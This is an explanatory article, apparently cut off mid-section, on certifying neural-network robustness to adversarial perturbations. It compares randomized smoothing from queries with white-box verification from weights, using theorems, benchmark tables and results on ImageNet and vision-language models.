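# Certifying Large Neural Networks: Randomized Smoothing from Queries or Verification from Weights

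## What a robustness certificate is and what access it needs

A robustness certificate guarantees that a neural network's decision stays the same for every altered version of an input within a stated limit. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Since 2013 researchers have known that networks which do well on ordinary inputs can fail on altered inputs that look almost identical to a person, and that an attacker can search for such failures. Certificates are one response to this problem. Demand for them came first from people who want to put networks into aircraft and cars, and now extends to foundation models, the large networks that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks.

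### One picture and one small change

An image classifier might sort small colour photographs into ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers, which we can take to lie between 0 and 1. It returns a score for each class and chooses the class with the highest score. If a small change to the numbers in a picture of a cat changes its choice from "cat" to "dog", the changed picture is an adversarial example.

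Engineers can train a network on such examples and then attack it again to test whether it resists. But Delattre and Cao (2025) recount in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* that many such defences failed once attackers adapted to them. A certificate also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided they stay inside the perturbation set, the set of all altered inputs that the guarantee must cover.

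Usually that set contains every input within some distance ε of the original, and two distances dominate the literature. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number. With ε = 1/255, every colour value in the cat picture may move by one brightness step of an ordinary image file, all of them at once and in any direction. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance,

$$\|x - x_0\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x_i - x_{0,i})^2},$$

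which works like a budget that an attacker can spend in one place or spread thinly. An ℓ2 limit of 0.5 allows a change of half the full range in one colour value. Spread evenly over all 3,072 values, the same budget buys a change of 0.5/√3072, about 0.009, or a little over two brightness steps each. A radius therefore means nothing until one knows the distance that goes with it. To cover the whole ℓ∞ set of radius 1/255 on this picture, an ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of about 0.22.

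Neither distance matches what a person would call a small change. Moving the camera slightly alters nearly every pixel, and some researchers instead define perturbation sets by the camera's movement. One such benchmark, for indoor robots, tests whether a classifier's answer stays the same when the camera moves by a hundred-thousandth of a metre.

### What a proof has to establish

Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, write the problem as a minimization. Let $f(x)_y$ be the network's score for class $y$, let $y_0$ be the right class, and let $B$ be the perturbation set around the original input. For each wrong class $y'$, define

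$$\mathcal{M}(y_0, y') = \min_{x \in B}\; \big[\, f(x)_{y_0} - f(x)_{y'} \,\big].$$

This is the smallest lead that "cat" has over "dog" anywhere in the set. If the smallest lead is positive against every wrong class, the decision cannot change within the set.

An attacker who finds a picture where "cat" leads by only 0.3 has shown that the minimum lead is 0.3 or less. A verifier instead computes a value that the minimum cannot fall below. If that value is 0.1, the picture is certified. If it is −0.4, the result is inconclusive, because a picture that fools the network may exist or the computed value may be too far below the true minimum.

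The certified radius is the largest distance from an input within which a method can guarantee that the network's decision stays the same. It can never exceed the distance to the nearest adversarial example and is often much smaller. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the guarantee holds at a given radius.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a report on an annual contest for verification tools, includes results for a seven-layer image network trained for certification. The network classified 83.54% of 10,000 pictures like the cat correctly, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, certified 66.04% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The tool reached its 1,000-second limit on another 6.58%, so the share of pictures on which the network is both correct and robust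 at that radius lies between 66.04% and 72.62%. A network of the same design, trained for a radius of 8/255, had a certified accuracy of 35.49% at that radius and an ordinary accuracy of 57.19%.

### Sound, complete, and almost certain

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true. Without soundness there is no certificate, and the contest's scoring reflects this by awarding 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for a wrong one. A verifier that is sound in theory may not be sound when run, because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic while networks run on rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues therefore had to write special rules for cases so close to the boundary that rounding could decide them.

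Completeness means that the verifier, given enough time, will either prove the claim or produce a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical statement of soundness and completeness from the developers of PyRAT, a French tool. They describe PyRAT as sound because the output ranges it computes always contain the true ones, and as complete for one simple class of networks because it always reaches a verdict on them eventually. Complete verification is NP-complete, so every known algorithm can take exponentially longer as the network grows. An incomplete verifier is faster but does not guarantee a verdict, and may return "unknown" for a network that is robust.

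The certificates in these examples are deterministic, so they have no chance of error if the calculation is sound. A probabilistic certificate is computed from random samples and has a small, stated probability of being wrong. Under the definition that Li and colleagues use, if an adversarial example exists, the method must refuse to certify with probability at least 1 − α, where α might be 0.001. The chance of error comes from the sampling, and the certificate still covers every perturbation in the set.

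Other methods described as "probabilistic" give weaker guarantees. Two of the 2026 contest entries, NNV and n2v, offer conformal inference for networks too large for their exact methods. Its guarantees typically apply to an input drawn at random from the set, so they are useful against sensor noise but much weaker against an attacker, who does not choose inputs at random.

### Queries or weights

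Query access means being able to send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Weight access means having the network's parameters and structure, so that a program can trace how each layer transforms its input. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while the Claude and GPT models are available only through an interface that returns answers (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*). The developer of a closed model therefore has both kinds of access, but an outside auditor has only query access unless the developer grants more.

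The certifier's access does not limit what the attacker may know. Certificates normally assume that the attacker has the complete network and unlimited time, even when the certifier could only query it.

It is not obvious that queries could ever be enough, because however many inputs a tester tries, an arbitrary function could misbehave on others between them. SobolBox, another contest entry, treats the network as a black box. It searches for the most extreme outputs and declares the property true if none that it finds violates it. Its developer describes such verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound", since the search can miss the true extreme.

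Randomized smoothing avoids the problem by certifying a different function. From the original model, called the base classifier, it builds a smoothed classifier, which returns the class that the base classifier gives most often when random noise is added to the input. Averaging over noise limits how fast the frequency of each class can change as the input moves, whatever the base classifier does. A theorem turns that limit into a radius within which the guarantee holds, but only for the smoothed classifier.

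### Why the parts of a transformer matter

The simplest networks in the verification literature alternate two steps. They multiply the numbers by a matrix of weights, and they apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A white-box verifier pushes ranges of values through those steps: if a number lies between −1 and 2 before ReLU, it lies between 0 and 2 afterwards. Every other operation needs a rule of its own, and the transformer, the design behind most foundation models, has several. It stacks many similar blocks, whose parts are these:

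- **Tokens** are the pieces of text or patches of an image that the network handles as separate lists of numbers.
- **Attention scores** measure how much each token should draw on each other token, and the network gets them by multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input.
- **Softmax** converts a token's scores into positive shares that add up to one, and the block mixes information from the tokens in those proportions.
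- **Normalization** rescales each token's numbers to a standard spread, usually by dividing them by a quantity computed from those same numbers.
- **The activation function** bends each number separately, as ReLU does, though transformers often use a smooth curve in its place.
- **The residual connection** adds what went into a step back to what came out, so that later blocks receive both.

A verifier that lacks a sound rule for any one of these cannot certify the network. Bright, a tool from the University of Kent, so far handles only ReLU networks with fully connected or convolutional layers. The library that α,β-CROWN is built on supports transformers, but its developers cut the two vision transformers they contributed to the contest down to two and three layers. They also replaced the usual normalization with a kind that, after training, only multiplies by and adds fixed numbers.

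Developers of large models keep adding new components. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists a new form of attention and a new activation function, the Sigmoid Tanh Unit, among the techniques in Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. K3 is also a mixture of experts, which means it sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. A similar design on a smaller scale has already caused difficulty for verifiers. One group wanted to submit a database system for verification in which a first network chooses which of several others runs next. That switch was difficult or impossible for the tools to handle, so the group trained a single larger network to do the whole job.

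A query method sends noisy inputs and counts the answers in the same way whatever the network's internal structure. The architecture still affects the result, because a base classifier that handles noise badly will have a small certified radius or none.

### From 13,000 parameters to 2.8 trillion

Researchers developed neural network verification on very small networks. A standard test case is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that advise aircraft on which way to turn to avoid collisions. Each has five inputs, 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. The largest network for which Ladner and colleagues list a size is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of its verification tasks let the attacker alter only one pixel. By comparison, the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has 1.5 billion parameters.

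Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, is a fair choice for the current end of the scale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts it 93 days behind the proprietary frontier as of 3 December 2026, and Amazon Ergo, another open-weight model, 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its model card (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*). It is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which has 93 layers and 104 billion parameters active at a time, according to that model's card (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*).

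| Network | Task | Parameters | Multiple of ACAS Xu |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 1 |
| Contest vision transformers | Small images, 10 classes | 68,000–76,000 | 5–6 |
| Contest CIFAR-100 networks | Small images, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 190–290 |
| VGGNet16 | Full-size photographs | 138 million | about 10,600 |
| GPT-2, largest version | Text | 1.5 billion | about 115,000 |
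| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Text and images | 2.8 trillion | about 215 million |

Parameter count is a crude measure of difficulty, which also depends on how many inputs may vary and how the network was trained. But the contest's transformers are the networks in this table most similar to a modern foundation model, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 36 million times as many parameters.

### Three views

Researchers disagree about how to certify large networks. Some would only query the model, because a method that doesn't inspect the network's internals doesn't depend on its size or architecture. In return, they accept a small chance that sampling error makes the certificate wrong, and a guarantee that covers the smoothed classifier rather than the original network.

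Others would analyse the weights to get a deterministic statement about the network itself. They expect better bounds and faster hardware to allow verifiers that began with ACAS Xu to handle larger networks.

The remaining view is that ordinary networks are hard to verify, so designers should build networks that are easy to verify from the start. One way is to keep each layer's Lipschitz constant at most 1, so that a change in the layer's input never causes a larger change in its output. A certified radius then follows almost directly from the margin between the scores of the top class and the runner-up. Delattre and Cao say this approach gives exact guarantees but find its architectures rigid and hard to scale.

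These are positions on method, and individual researchers move between them. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University co-wrote the 2019 paper that proved the standard theorem for randomized smoothing. In 2021 Kolter also co-wrote the paper introducing β-CROWN, one of the algorithms in the contest-winning verifier, and a paper on layers that preserve distances by construction.

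## The case for smoothing: a certificate from queries alone

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) started from the problem that every existing method of certifying neural networks had trouble with networks large enough for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Exact methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations. The faster approximate methods either assumed a particular architecture or needed extensive rework for each new one. The researchers doubted that anyone could feasibly "reason in any sophisticated way about the decision boundaries" of a large network.

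Randomized smoothing avoids reasoning about the network's weights by certifying the smoothed classifier, whose votes anyone with query access can sample. Defending against an attacker then means classifying noisy pictures well, which is a familiar machine learning problem.

Two earlier groups had proved guarantees for the same construction, and one of them had used it to train the first certifiably robust ImageNet classifier. But the smoothed classifier was always robust within a larger radius than they could prove. Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius that can be proved from the votes alone.

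### The theorem

Let $f$ be the base classifier, $g$ the smoothed classifier and $x$ the input. The noise ε is Gaussian and independent for every number in $x$, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. In symbols,

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ \Pr\big[f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose that $f$ returns the top class with probability at least $p_A$ and any other class with probability at most $p_B$, where $p_A$ is at least as large as $p_B$. Then $g$ returns the same class for every input at an ℓ2 distance from $x$ of less than

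$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses it: $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)$ is 0, $\Phi^{-1}(0.84)$ is about 1 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33. Certifiers usually lump all the losing classes together and set $p_B = 1 - p_A$. Because $\Phi^{-1}(1-p) = -\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the formula then shrinks to its two-class form,

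$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The radius is therefore about σ for a class that wins 84% of the votes and zero for one that wins half.

### Why the worst case is a half-space

Suppose there are two classes, "cat" and "dog", and an attacker shifts a picture $x$ by $\delta$. Noisy copies of the original picture form a Gaussian cloud centred on $x$, and noisy copies of the altered picture form an identical cloud centred on $x + \delta$. We know that $f$ returns "cat" for a share $p$ of the original cloud, and we need to know how small the "cat" share of the shifted cloud could be.

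The certifier has no idea where in the space of pictures $f$ returns "cat", so it must allow for the most damaging arrangement. That is the region which holds a share $p$ of the original cloud and as little as possible of the shifted one. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, gives the recipe. Fill the region point by point, beginning where the shifted cloud is thinnest relative to the original, and stop when the region holds $p$. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, the ratio of the shifted density to the original density at a point $z$ is

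$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta^{\top}(z-x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The ratio depends on $z$ only through $\delta^{\top}(z-x)$, which measures how far $z$ lies from $x$ in the direction of the attack. Points with equal ratios therefore form flat sheets at right angles to $\delta$, and filling in order of the ratio gives a half-space, which is everything on one side of such a sheet. The worst possible classifier returns "cat" on the near side of the sheet and "dog" beyond it.

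What remains is a calculation in one dimension. Along the direction of δ the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so a half-space that holds a share $p$ of the original cloud has its boundary at a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$. The attack moves the centre of the cloud towards that boundary by $\|\delta\|_2$. The share of the shifted cloud still on the "cat" side is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

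For the worst-case classifier, the vote share for "cat" stays above one half exactly when $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The real $f$ does at least as well, since no classifier with the same vote share on the original input does worse.

This proof does not depend on the network's architecture, because the certifier allows for every region with a share $p$ of the cloud. A convolutional network, a transformer, a mixture of experts and a lookup table all correspond to some such region, and the theorem even covers an $f$ that gives random answers. A white-box verifier must bound softmax and normalization steps one by one, but here they affect the result only through $p$, which the certifier can estimate from queries alone.

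This generality also limits the method. Nobody can prove a larger radius from the votes alone, because the base classifier could be a half-space classifier, whose answer changes just beyond $R$. For a linear classifier, the formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary. A real network seldom has a flat boundary facing the attack, so its smoothed version may be robust well beyond $R$, but proving this would require information that queries on noisy copies of one picture do not supply.

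### From votes to a radius

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network. The procedure that Cohen and colleagues call CERTIFY estimates it from samples:

1. Run $f$ on a small batch of noisy copies, 100 in their experiments, and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run $f$ on a fresh and much larger batch of $n$ copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes $k$ for the candidate.
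3. Compute from $k$ and $n$ a lower bound on $p$ that has a probability of at most α of being too high.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the class and the radius that follows from the bound. Otherwise abstain.

The second batch has to be fresh because a class that won a sample tends to look stronger in that sample than it is. The lower bound is the Clopper–Pearson bound from 1934, the value of $p$ at which $k$ or more votes out of $n$ would occur with probability exactly α. It equals the beta distribution quantile $\mathrm{Beta}^{-1}(\alpha;\, k,\, n-k+1)$.

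Suppose σ is 0.5 and α is 0.001, and $f$ returns "cat" for 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies. The observed share is 0.99, and the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is about 0.989. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.989)$ is about 2.29, the radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or just under 1.15. Using the observed 0.99 directly would have given 1.16, so allowing for sampling error reduces the radius by less than 2%. If $f$ returned "cat" for 60,000 copies, the radius would drop to about 0.12. At 50,200, the lower bound would fall below one half, and the procedure would abstain even though "cat" was the most common answer. For scale, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 covers a change of 25 brightness steps in each of 100 pixels.

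With probability at least 1 − α over the random noise, $g$ is constant within any radius that CERTIFY returns. *LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on networks redesigned for certification, objects to the remaining chance of error. It accepts that smoothing usually keeps the error rate below 0.1%, but argues that even this is too much where a guarantee must be absolute, and that lowering it takes many more samples. The first point is fair, since no number of samples brings α to zero. Whether lowering α takes many more samples depends on the vote. In the example above, cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a million, with the same 99,000 votes, lowers the radius only from about 1.145 to about 1.135. Extra samples matter most when the vote is nearly unanimous, because the sample count then caps the radius.

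The smoothed classifier also has to sample to make a prediction, though naming a class takes far fewer copies than certifying one. A companion procedure, PREDICT, runs a statistical test on the votes for the top two classes and abstains if the winner is unclear. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of pictures with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can raise that rate without making $g$ wrong by altering a picture so that it falls near the edge of the certified radius, where the vote may be almost tied.

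Using ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, as the base classifier, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.0. No other certified defence then worked on ImageNet. On smaller images, where there were rivals, they applied smoothing to the same small network that the strongest rival used, and smoothing still did better at all but the smallest radii. Smoothing doesn't require restraining the base classifier during training, and they attributed its advantage to the rival's training method, which restrained the network so heavily that many of its weights became zero.

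### Noise, and models that were never trained on it

The theorem holds for any $f$, but the radius is useful only if $f$ still recognises the picture under the noise, which is very large. An ImageNet picture is usually represented by 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Noise with σ = 0.5 moves it by a distance of about 0.5 × √150,528, or 194, to protect it against an attack of length about 1. Noise on that scale masks the attacker's change, but it also produces pictures that hardly overlap with natural ones, and training on clean pictures alone does not teach a network to classify them.

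Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifiers on noisy pictures. That works, but the user of a closed model cannot control its training. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, object to the whole approach on these grounds. They show that certified accuracy falls sharply on both CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures like the cat, and ImageNet when the base classifier has not been trained on noise. They argue that, in practice, smoothing works much less well as an add-on to finished models than the theorem suggests.

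*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) had already offered an answer. It passes each noisy copy through a denoiser $D$, a model that removes noise from an input, before the copy reaches the original classifier $f$. The theorem holds for any function, including the combination $f(D(\cdot))$, so the original classifier doesn't need to change.

The denoiser worked better when the group trained it not just to restore the picture but also to preserve the label that the classifier gives the clean picture, even though this left strange artefacts in the restored images. With access to the classifier's weights, they could train the denoiser against the classifier itself. Without access, they trained it against substitute classifiers and relied on it also working with the real one. For an unmodified ResNet-50 on ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 4% with no denoiser, 31%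 with the denoiser trained on substitutes and 33% with the one trained on the real network. A ResNet-50 trained on noisy pictures reached 52% in the same comparison.

They also tried the method on four commercial image services, from Microsoft Azure, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, whose models are secret. They sent each service 100 noisy copies of each of 100 ImageNet pictures and computed certificates from the labels it returned. On all four, the denoiser raised certified accuracy above that of smoothing alone. The experiment was small because every query cost money, but it didn't require knowing what kind of model each service used.

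### Borrowing a diffusion model

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, noticed that people working on image generation had meanwhile built far better denoisers. These image generators, called diffusion models, are trained to remove Gaussian noise from pictures at many noise levels. To generate an image, a diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

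Fitting such a model into smoothing takes one line of algebra. At its step $t$, a diffusion model expects a picture scaled by $\sqrt{a_t}$ with noise of variance $1 - a_t$ added, where $a_t$ is a known constant that shrinks as $t$ grows. Smoothing supplies an unscaled picture with noise of variance σ². The two match if one chooses the step at which

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-a_t}{a_t}$$

and multiplies the noisy picture by $\sqrt{a_t}$. The diffusion model then estimates the clean picture in a single pass. Running the usual many-step process instead gave sharper pictures but worse certificates, because each step adds fresh noise and the model fills the gaps with invented detail. A later test with a sampler that adds no fresh noise reversed this result on CIFAR-10, at the price of 35 passes per copy.

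The diffusion model had 552 million parameters. It was followed by BEiT-large, a vision transformer with 305 million parameters that classifies 88.6% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly. The group downloaded both models and used them without retraining. Using 10,000 noisy copies of each of 1,000 test pictures, they certified 71.1% of the pictures at radius 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best by any method. The classifier alone has about 4,000 times as many parameters as the largest vision transformer in the verification contest, and the group left its attention, softmax and normalization unchanged.

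The most persuasive argument for smoothing is that other people's progress on image generation and classification leads to better certificates without new proofs. In a further experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard classifier reached 60.1% accuracy on images with noise at σ = 0.5 that had been cleaned by a denoiser trained only at that noise level. With a denoiser trained on the full range of noise levels that diffusion models use, it reached 72.3%.

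The off-the-shelf models did less well at large radii. With σ = 1.0, the diffusion model sometimes turned the noisy image into a picture of something else, so the classifier predicted the wrong class. Certified accuracy at radius 3.0 was 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method, which had trained its classifiers for the task.

### The best ImageNet results

Most later gains have come from adapting the classifier to the denoiser's mistakes. In *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) treat a denoised picture as a hallucination if the classifier no longer assigns it to the right class, and leave such pictures out of further training. They reason that teaching a classifier to call a picture a cat when the denoiser has turned it into a dog makes the classifier worse. They raised certified accuracy at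 radius 2.0 from 29.5% to 39.4% by updating 1% of the classifier's parameters.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, do nearly the opposite. They point out that the denoiser never estimates the noise perfectly, so a denoised picture equals the original plus a leftover error. For each training picture, they search for the noise that makes this error most confusing and train the classifier on the result. Their figures are the highest so far at most radii, but they come from only 100 pictures, so the margin of error at radius 0.5 is roughly nine points either way. At radius 2.0 they report 40%, no real improvement on the 39.4% that Jang and colleagues reached by discarding the hard cases.

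Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, do without the separate denoiser. They train a single vision transformer to give matching internal representations to the same picture at neighbouring noise levels, then fine-tune it to classify the picture. This model needs far less compute to run than the unmodified pair of models, and beats them at radii of 1.5 and above.

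| Work | Pictures tested | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 500 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Lei and colleagues | 500 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 100 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 has hardly improved since 2022, because 74% on 100 images is statistically indistinguishable from 71.1% on 1,000. The progress has been at larger radii, and it has required retraining the classifier. Diffusion models were still ahead in 2026. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) introduces a method that is 9 to 12 times faster than the leading diffusion pipelines and beats every other method in its ImageNet comparison except those pipelines.

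Lin and colleagues report higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing without any noise training, but their numbers do not belong in the table. They use the network's weights to approximate how its outputs would vary under noise, then sample from that approximation instead of running the network on noisy copies of the input. The Clopper–Pearson bound therefore limits only the sampling error, not the gap between the approximation and the network.

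### Choosing the noise for each picture

Each row of the table makes its method look slightly better than it is, because researchers report the best noise level for each radius and no single classifier achieves the whole row. In the experiments of Carlini and colleagues, certified accuracy of 71.1% at radius 0.5 needs σ = 0.25. At that setting, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 is zero, because 10,000 samples cannot certify a radius of 4σ. Certifying anything at radius 2.0 took σ = 1.0, which cuts certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 50.0%. The noise also lowers accuracy on unattacked images. A classifier that is 88.6% accurate without smoothing falls to 82.8% with σ = 0.25, 77.1% with σ = 0.5 and 60.0% with σ = 1.0.

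Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, reply that the noise level can differ between pictures. They found that the level giving the largest radius varies widely across CIFAR-10 test pictures. A picture that stays recognisable under heavy noise can have a large radius, while one that noise obscures more easily does better with light noise and a small radius.

However, the proof has a gap if a program chooses the noise for each picture, because the theorem compares two clouds of the same width. Suppose the program chooses σ = 0.5 for the original cat picture, and an attacker can change the picture slightly so that the program chooses σ = 1.0. The vote on the altered picture then comes from a different smoothed classifier, which the certificate for σ = 0.5 doesn't cover. Since an attacker might change the choice of noise, that choice needs its own certificate.

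Sun and colleagues obtain that certificate by training a second, smaller network whose classes are the permitted noise levels, and smoothing it with a fixed amount of noise. CERTIFY gives a radius $R_\sigma$ within which the chosen level cannot change. The main classifier, smoothed at that level, gives a radius $R_c$ within which the class cannot change at that level. Both guarantees hold within the smaller radius, so the ordinary theorem applies there. If the noise level cannot change within a distance of 0.9 and the label "cat" cannot change within 1.2, the certified radius is 0.9. The error probabilities of the two stages add, so each stage runs with half of the permitted α. Earlier schemes kept the noise constant around each input by storing regions of the input space as test pictures arrived, which made an answer depend on earlier pictures.

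On ImageNet they used the same diffusion model and BEiT classifier as Carlini and colleagues, with a ResNet-50 choosing between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0. Multiscale, the leading earlier method for varying the noise, uses the largest noise level at which it can certify the image.

| Noise level | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
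| Fixed at 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual, original classifier | 67.8% | 54.6% | 40.4% | 28.0% | 15.6% |
| Dual, fine-tuned classifier | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The paper's main reported gains on ImageNet are relative improvements over Multiscale of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Multiscale still does better at radius 2.0. Plain smoothing with σ fixed at 0.5 does better than the dual method at the first three radii, even without fine-tuning. The dual method provides one classifier that certifies some inputs at every radius in the table. Compared with σ fixed at 0.5, it loses between one and five points at radii 0.5 to 1.5 and gains 17 points at radius 2.0. It therefore makes the accuracy lost to noise easier to manage but does not eliminate the loss. On CIFAR-10, it added about 60%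 to certification time.

### Vision-language models and the largest models so far

The classifiers above have a fixed list of classes. A vision-language model such as OpenAI's CLIP instead scores how well a picture matches any piece of text, so a user can build a classifier by writing a description of each class. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) reports very limited certificates for CLIP on its own when noise is added to the original picture. Its main results come from adding the noise after CLIP's resizing step, and for small pictures the certified radius is considerably smaller when converted back to the original picture.

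*Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) also uses a denoiser, placing a text-to-image generator in front of CLIP and adapting it to the task with a few images that the generator produces. The method needs no real training data, and it gave better certificates than earlier approaches that used the full training set.

PromptSmooth, a method for medical vision-language models, which match scans and other clinical images to descriptions, adapts the text side instead. Prompt learning leaves a pretrained model almost unchanged and adjusts only the text prompt that goes in with the image. According to the review *Taming Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), PromptSmooth learns prompts that keep such a model accurate under varying levels of Gaussian noise, with much less computation. Smoothing needs a base classifier with this accuracy under noise,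 and prompt learning provides it without retraining a large model on noisy images. Learning a prompt usually requires gradients from inside the model, though, so an outside user of a closed service could not normally do it. Once the prompt has been learned, certification again only requires counting votes.

Models that write free text have no classes to vote on. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) therefore adds a judge that sorts each answer into categories, such as harmful and harmless, and then smooths the combined system. The certificate covers the answer's category but not its wording, and it depends on the judge as much as on the model.

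Among image classifiers, the largest smoothed systems with published ImageNet certificates appear to be the 2022 pairing of a denoiser and BEiT, with 857 million parameters in total, and the dual version, which adds a ResNet-50 to the same pair. The largest certified image classifiers overall use a rival approach. *LipNeXt* reports deterministic certificates for redesigned vision networks with more than a billion parameters. Vision-language models that write answers commonly have several billion parameters, so smoothing has probably been used to certify larger models than these, though only for the narrower question of which category an answer falls into.

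## The case for white-box verifiers: bounds computed from the weights

Randomized smoothing scales to large models by certifying a smoothed version of the network instead of the original. White-box verifiers use the original network's weights to try to prove that a property holds for every input in a set. *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM Based Specifications* (2023) describes the result as "provable and deterministic guarantees" that a network meets a specification.

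A proof computed from the weights doesn't rest on samples, so there is no error probability to choose or to explain to a regulator. The network also runs unchanged. It makes each prediction in one pass instead of taking a vote over noisy copies of the input, and it loses no accuracy to noise.

### Properties beyond robustness

A specification combines constraints on a network's inputs with constraints on its outputs. Robustness around one picture is one example. For ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, engineers may want proof that neither sharp turn is ranked as the worst option when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Collins Aerospace, which wants aviation authorities to approve networks for aircraft, gave the annual verification contest networks that predict how long a mechanical part will last. Some of its specifications require the prediction to stay within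 an expected range whenever the sensor readings lie in given ranges. Other specifications concern how badly a network that plans the flow of electricity could violate the power grid's limits.

Some specifications have no central input for a smoothing method to add noise to. A safety certificate for a controller, for example, must hold at every state the machine could be in. Since 2026 the contest's specification language has also allowed claims about several networks at once, or about one network applied to two inputs, such as the claim that a larger input never produces a smaller output.

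The same freedom lets an engineer specify image changes without using pixel distances. *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM Based Specifications* points out that no convenient formula describes a change of pose or viewpoint, but a generative model can learn such changes from data. The engineer then attaches the generator to the front of the classifier and verifies the pair as one network, with the generator's settings as inputs. One contest benchmark does this with a generator that slants handwritten digits, and six tools settled all 72 of its instances in 2026. The guarantee covers only images the generator can produce.

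When a property fails, a complete verifier eventually returns an input that violates it, which an engineer can inspect or use in further training, whereas the smoothing procedure, CERTIFY, can only abstain. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, which won the main track of the 2026 contest, produced 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs in that track.

### Interval bounds

A verifier has to bound the network's output over a whole set of inputs at once. The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, carries a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ for every number through the layers. Suppose a layer computes $y = Wx + b$. Its lowest possible output pairs positive weights with the lower limits of the inputs and negative weights with the upper limits:

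$$l_y = W^+ l_x + W^- u_x + b, \qquad u_y = W^+ u_x + W^- l_x + b.$$

Here $W^+$ keeps the positive weights and sets the others to zero, and $W^-$ does the same for the negative ones. The ReLU then replaces any negative bound with zero.

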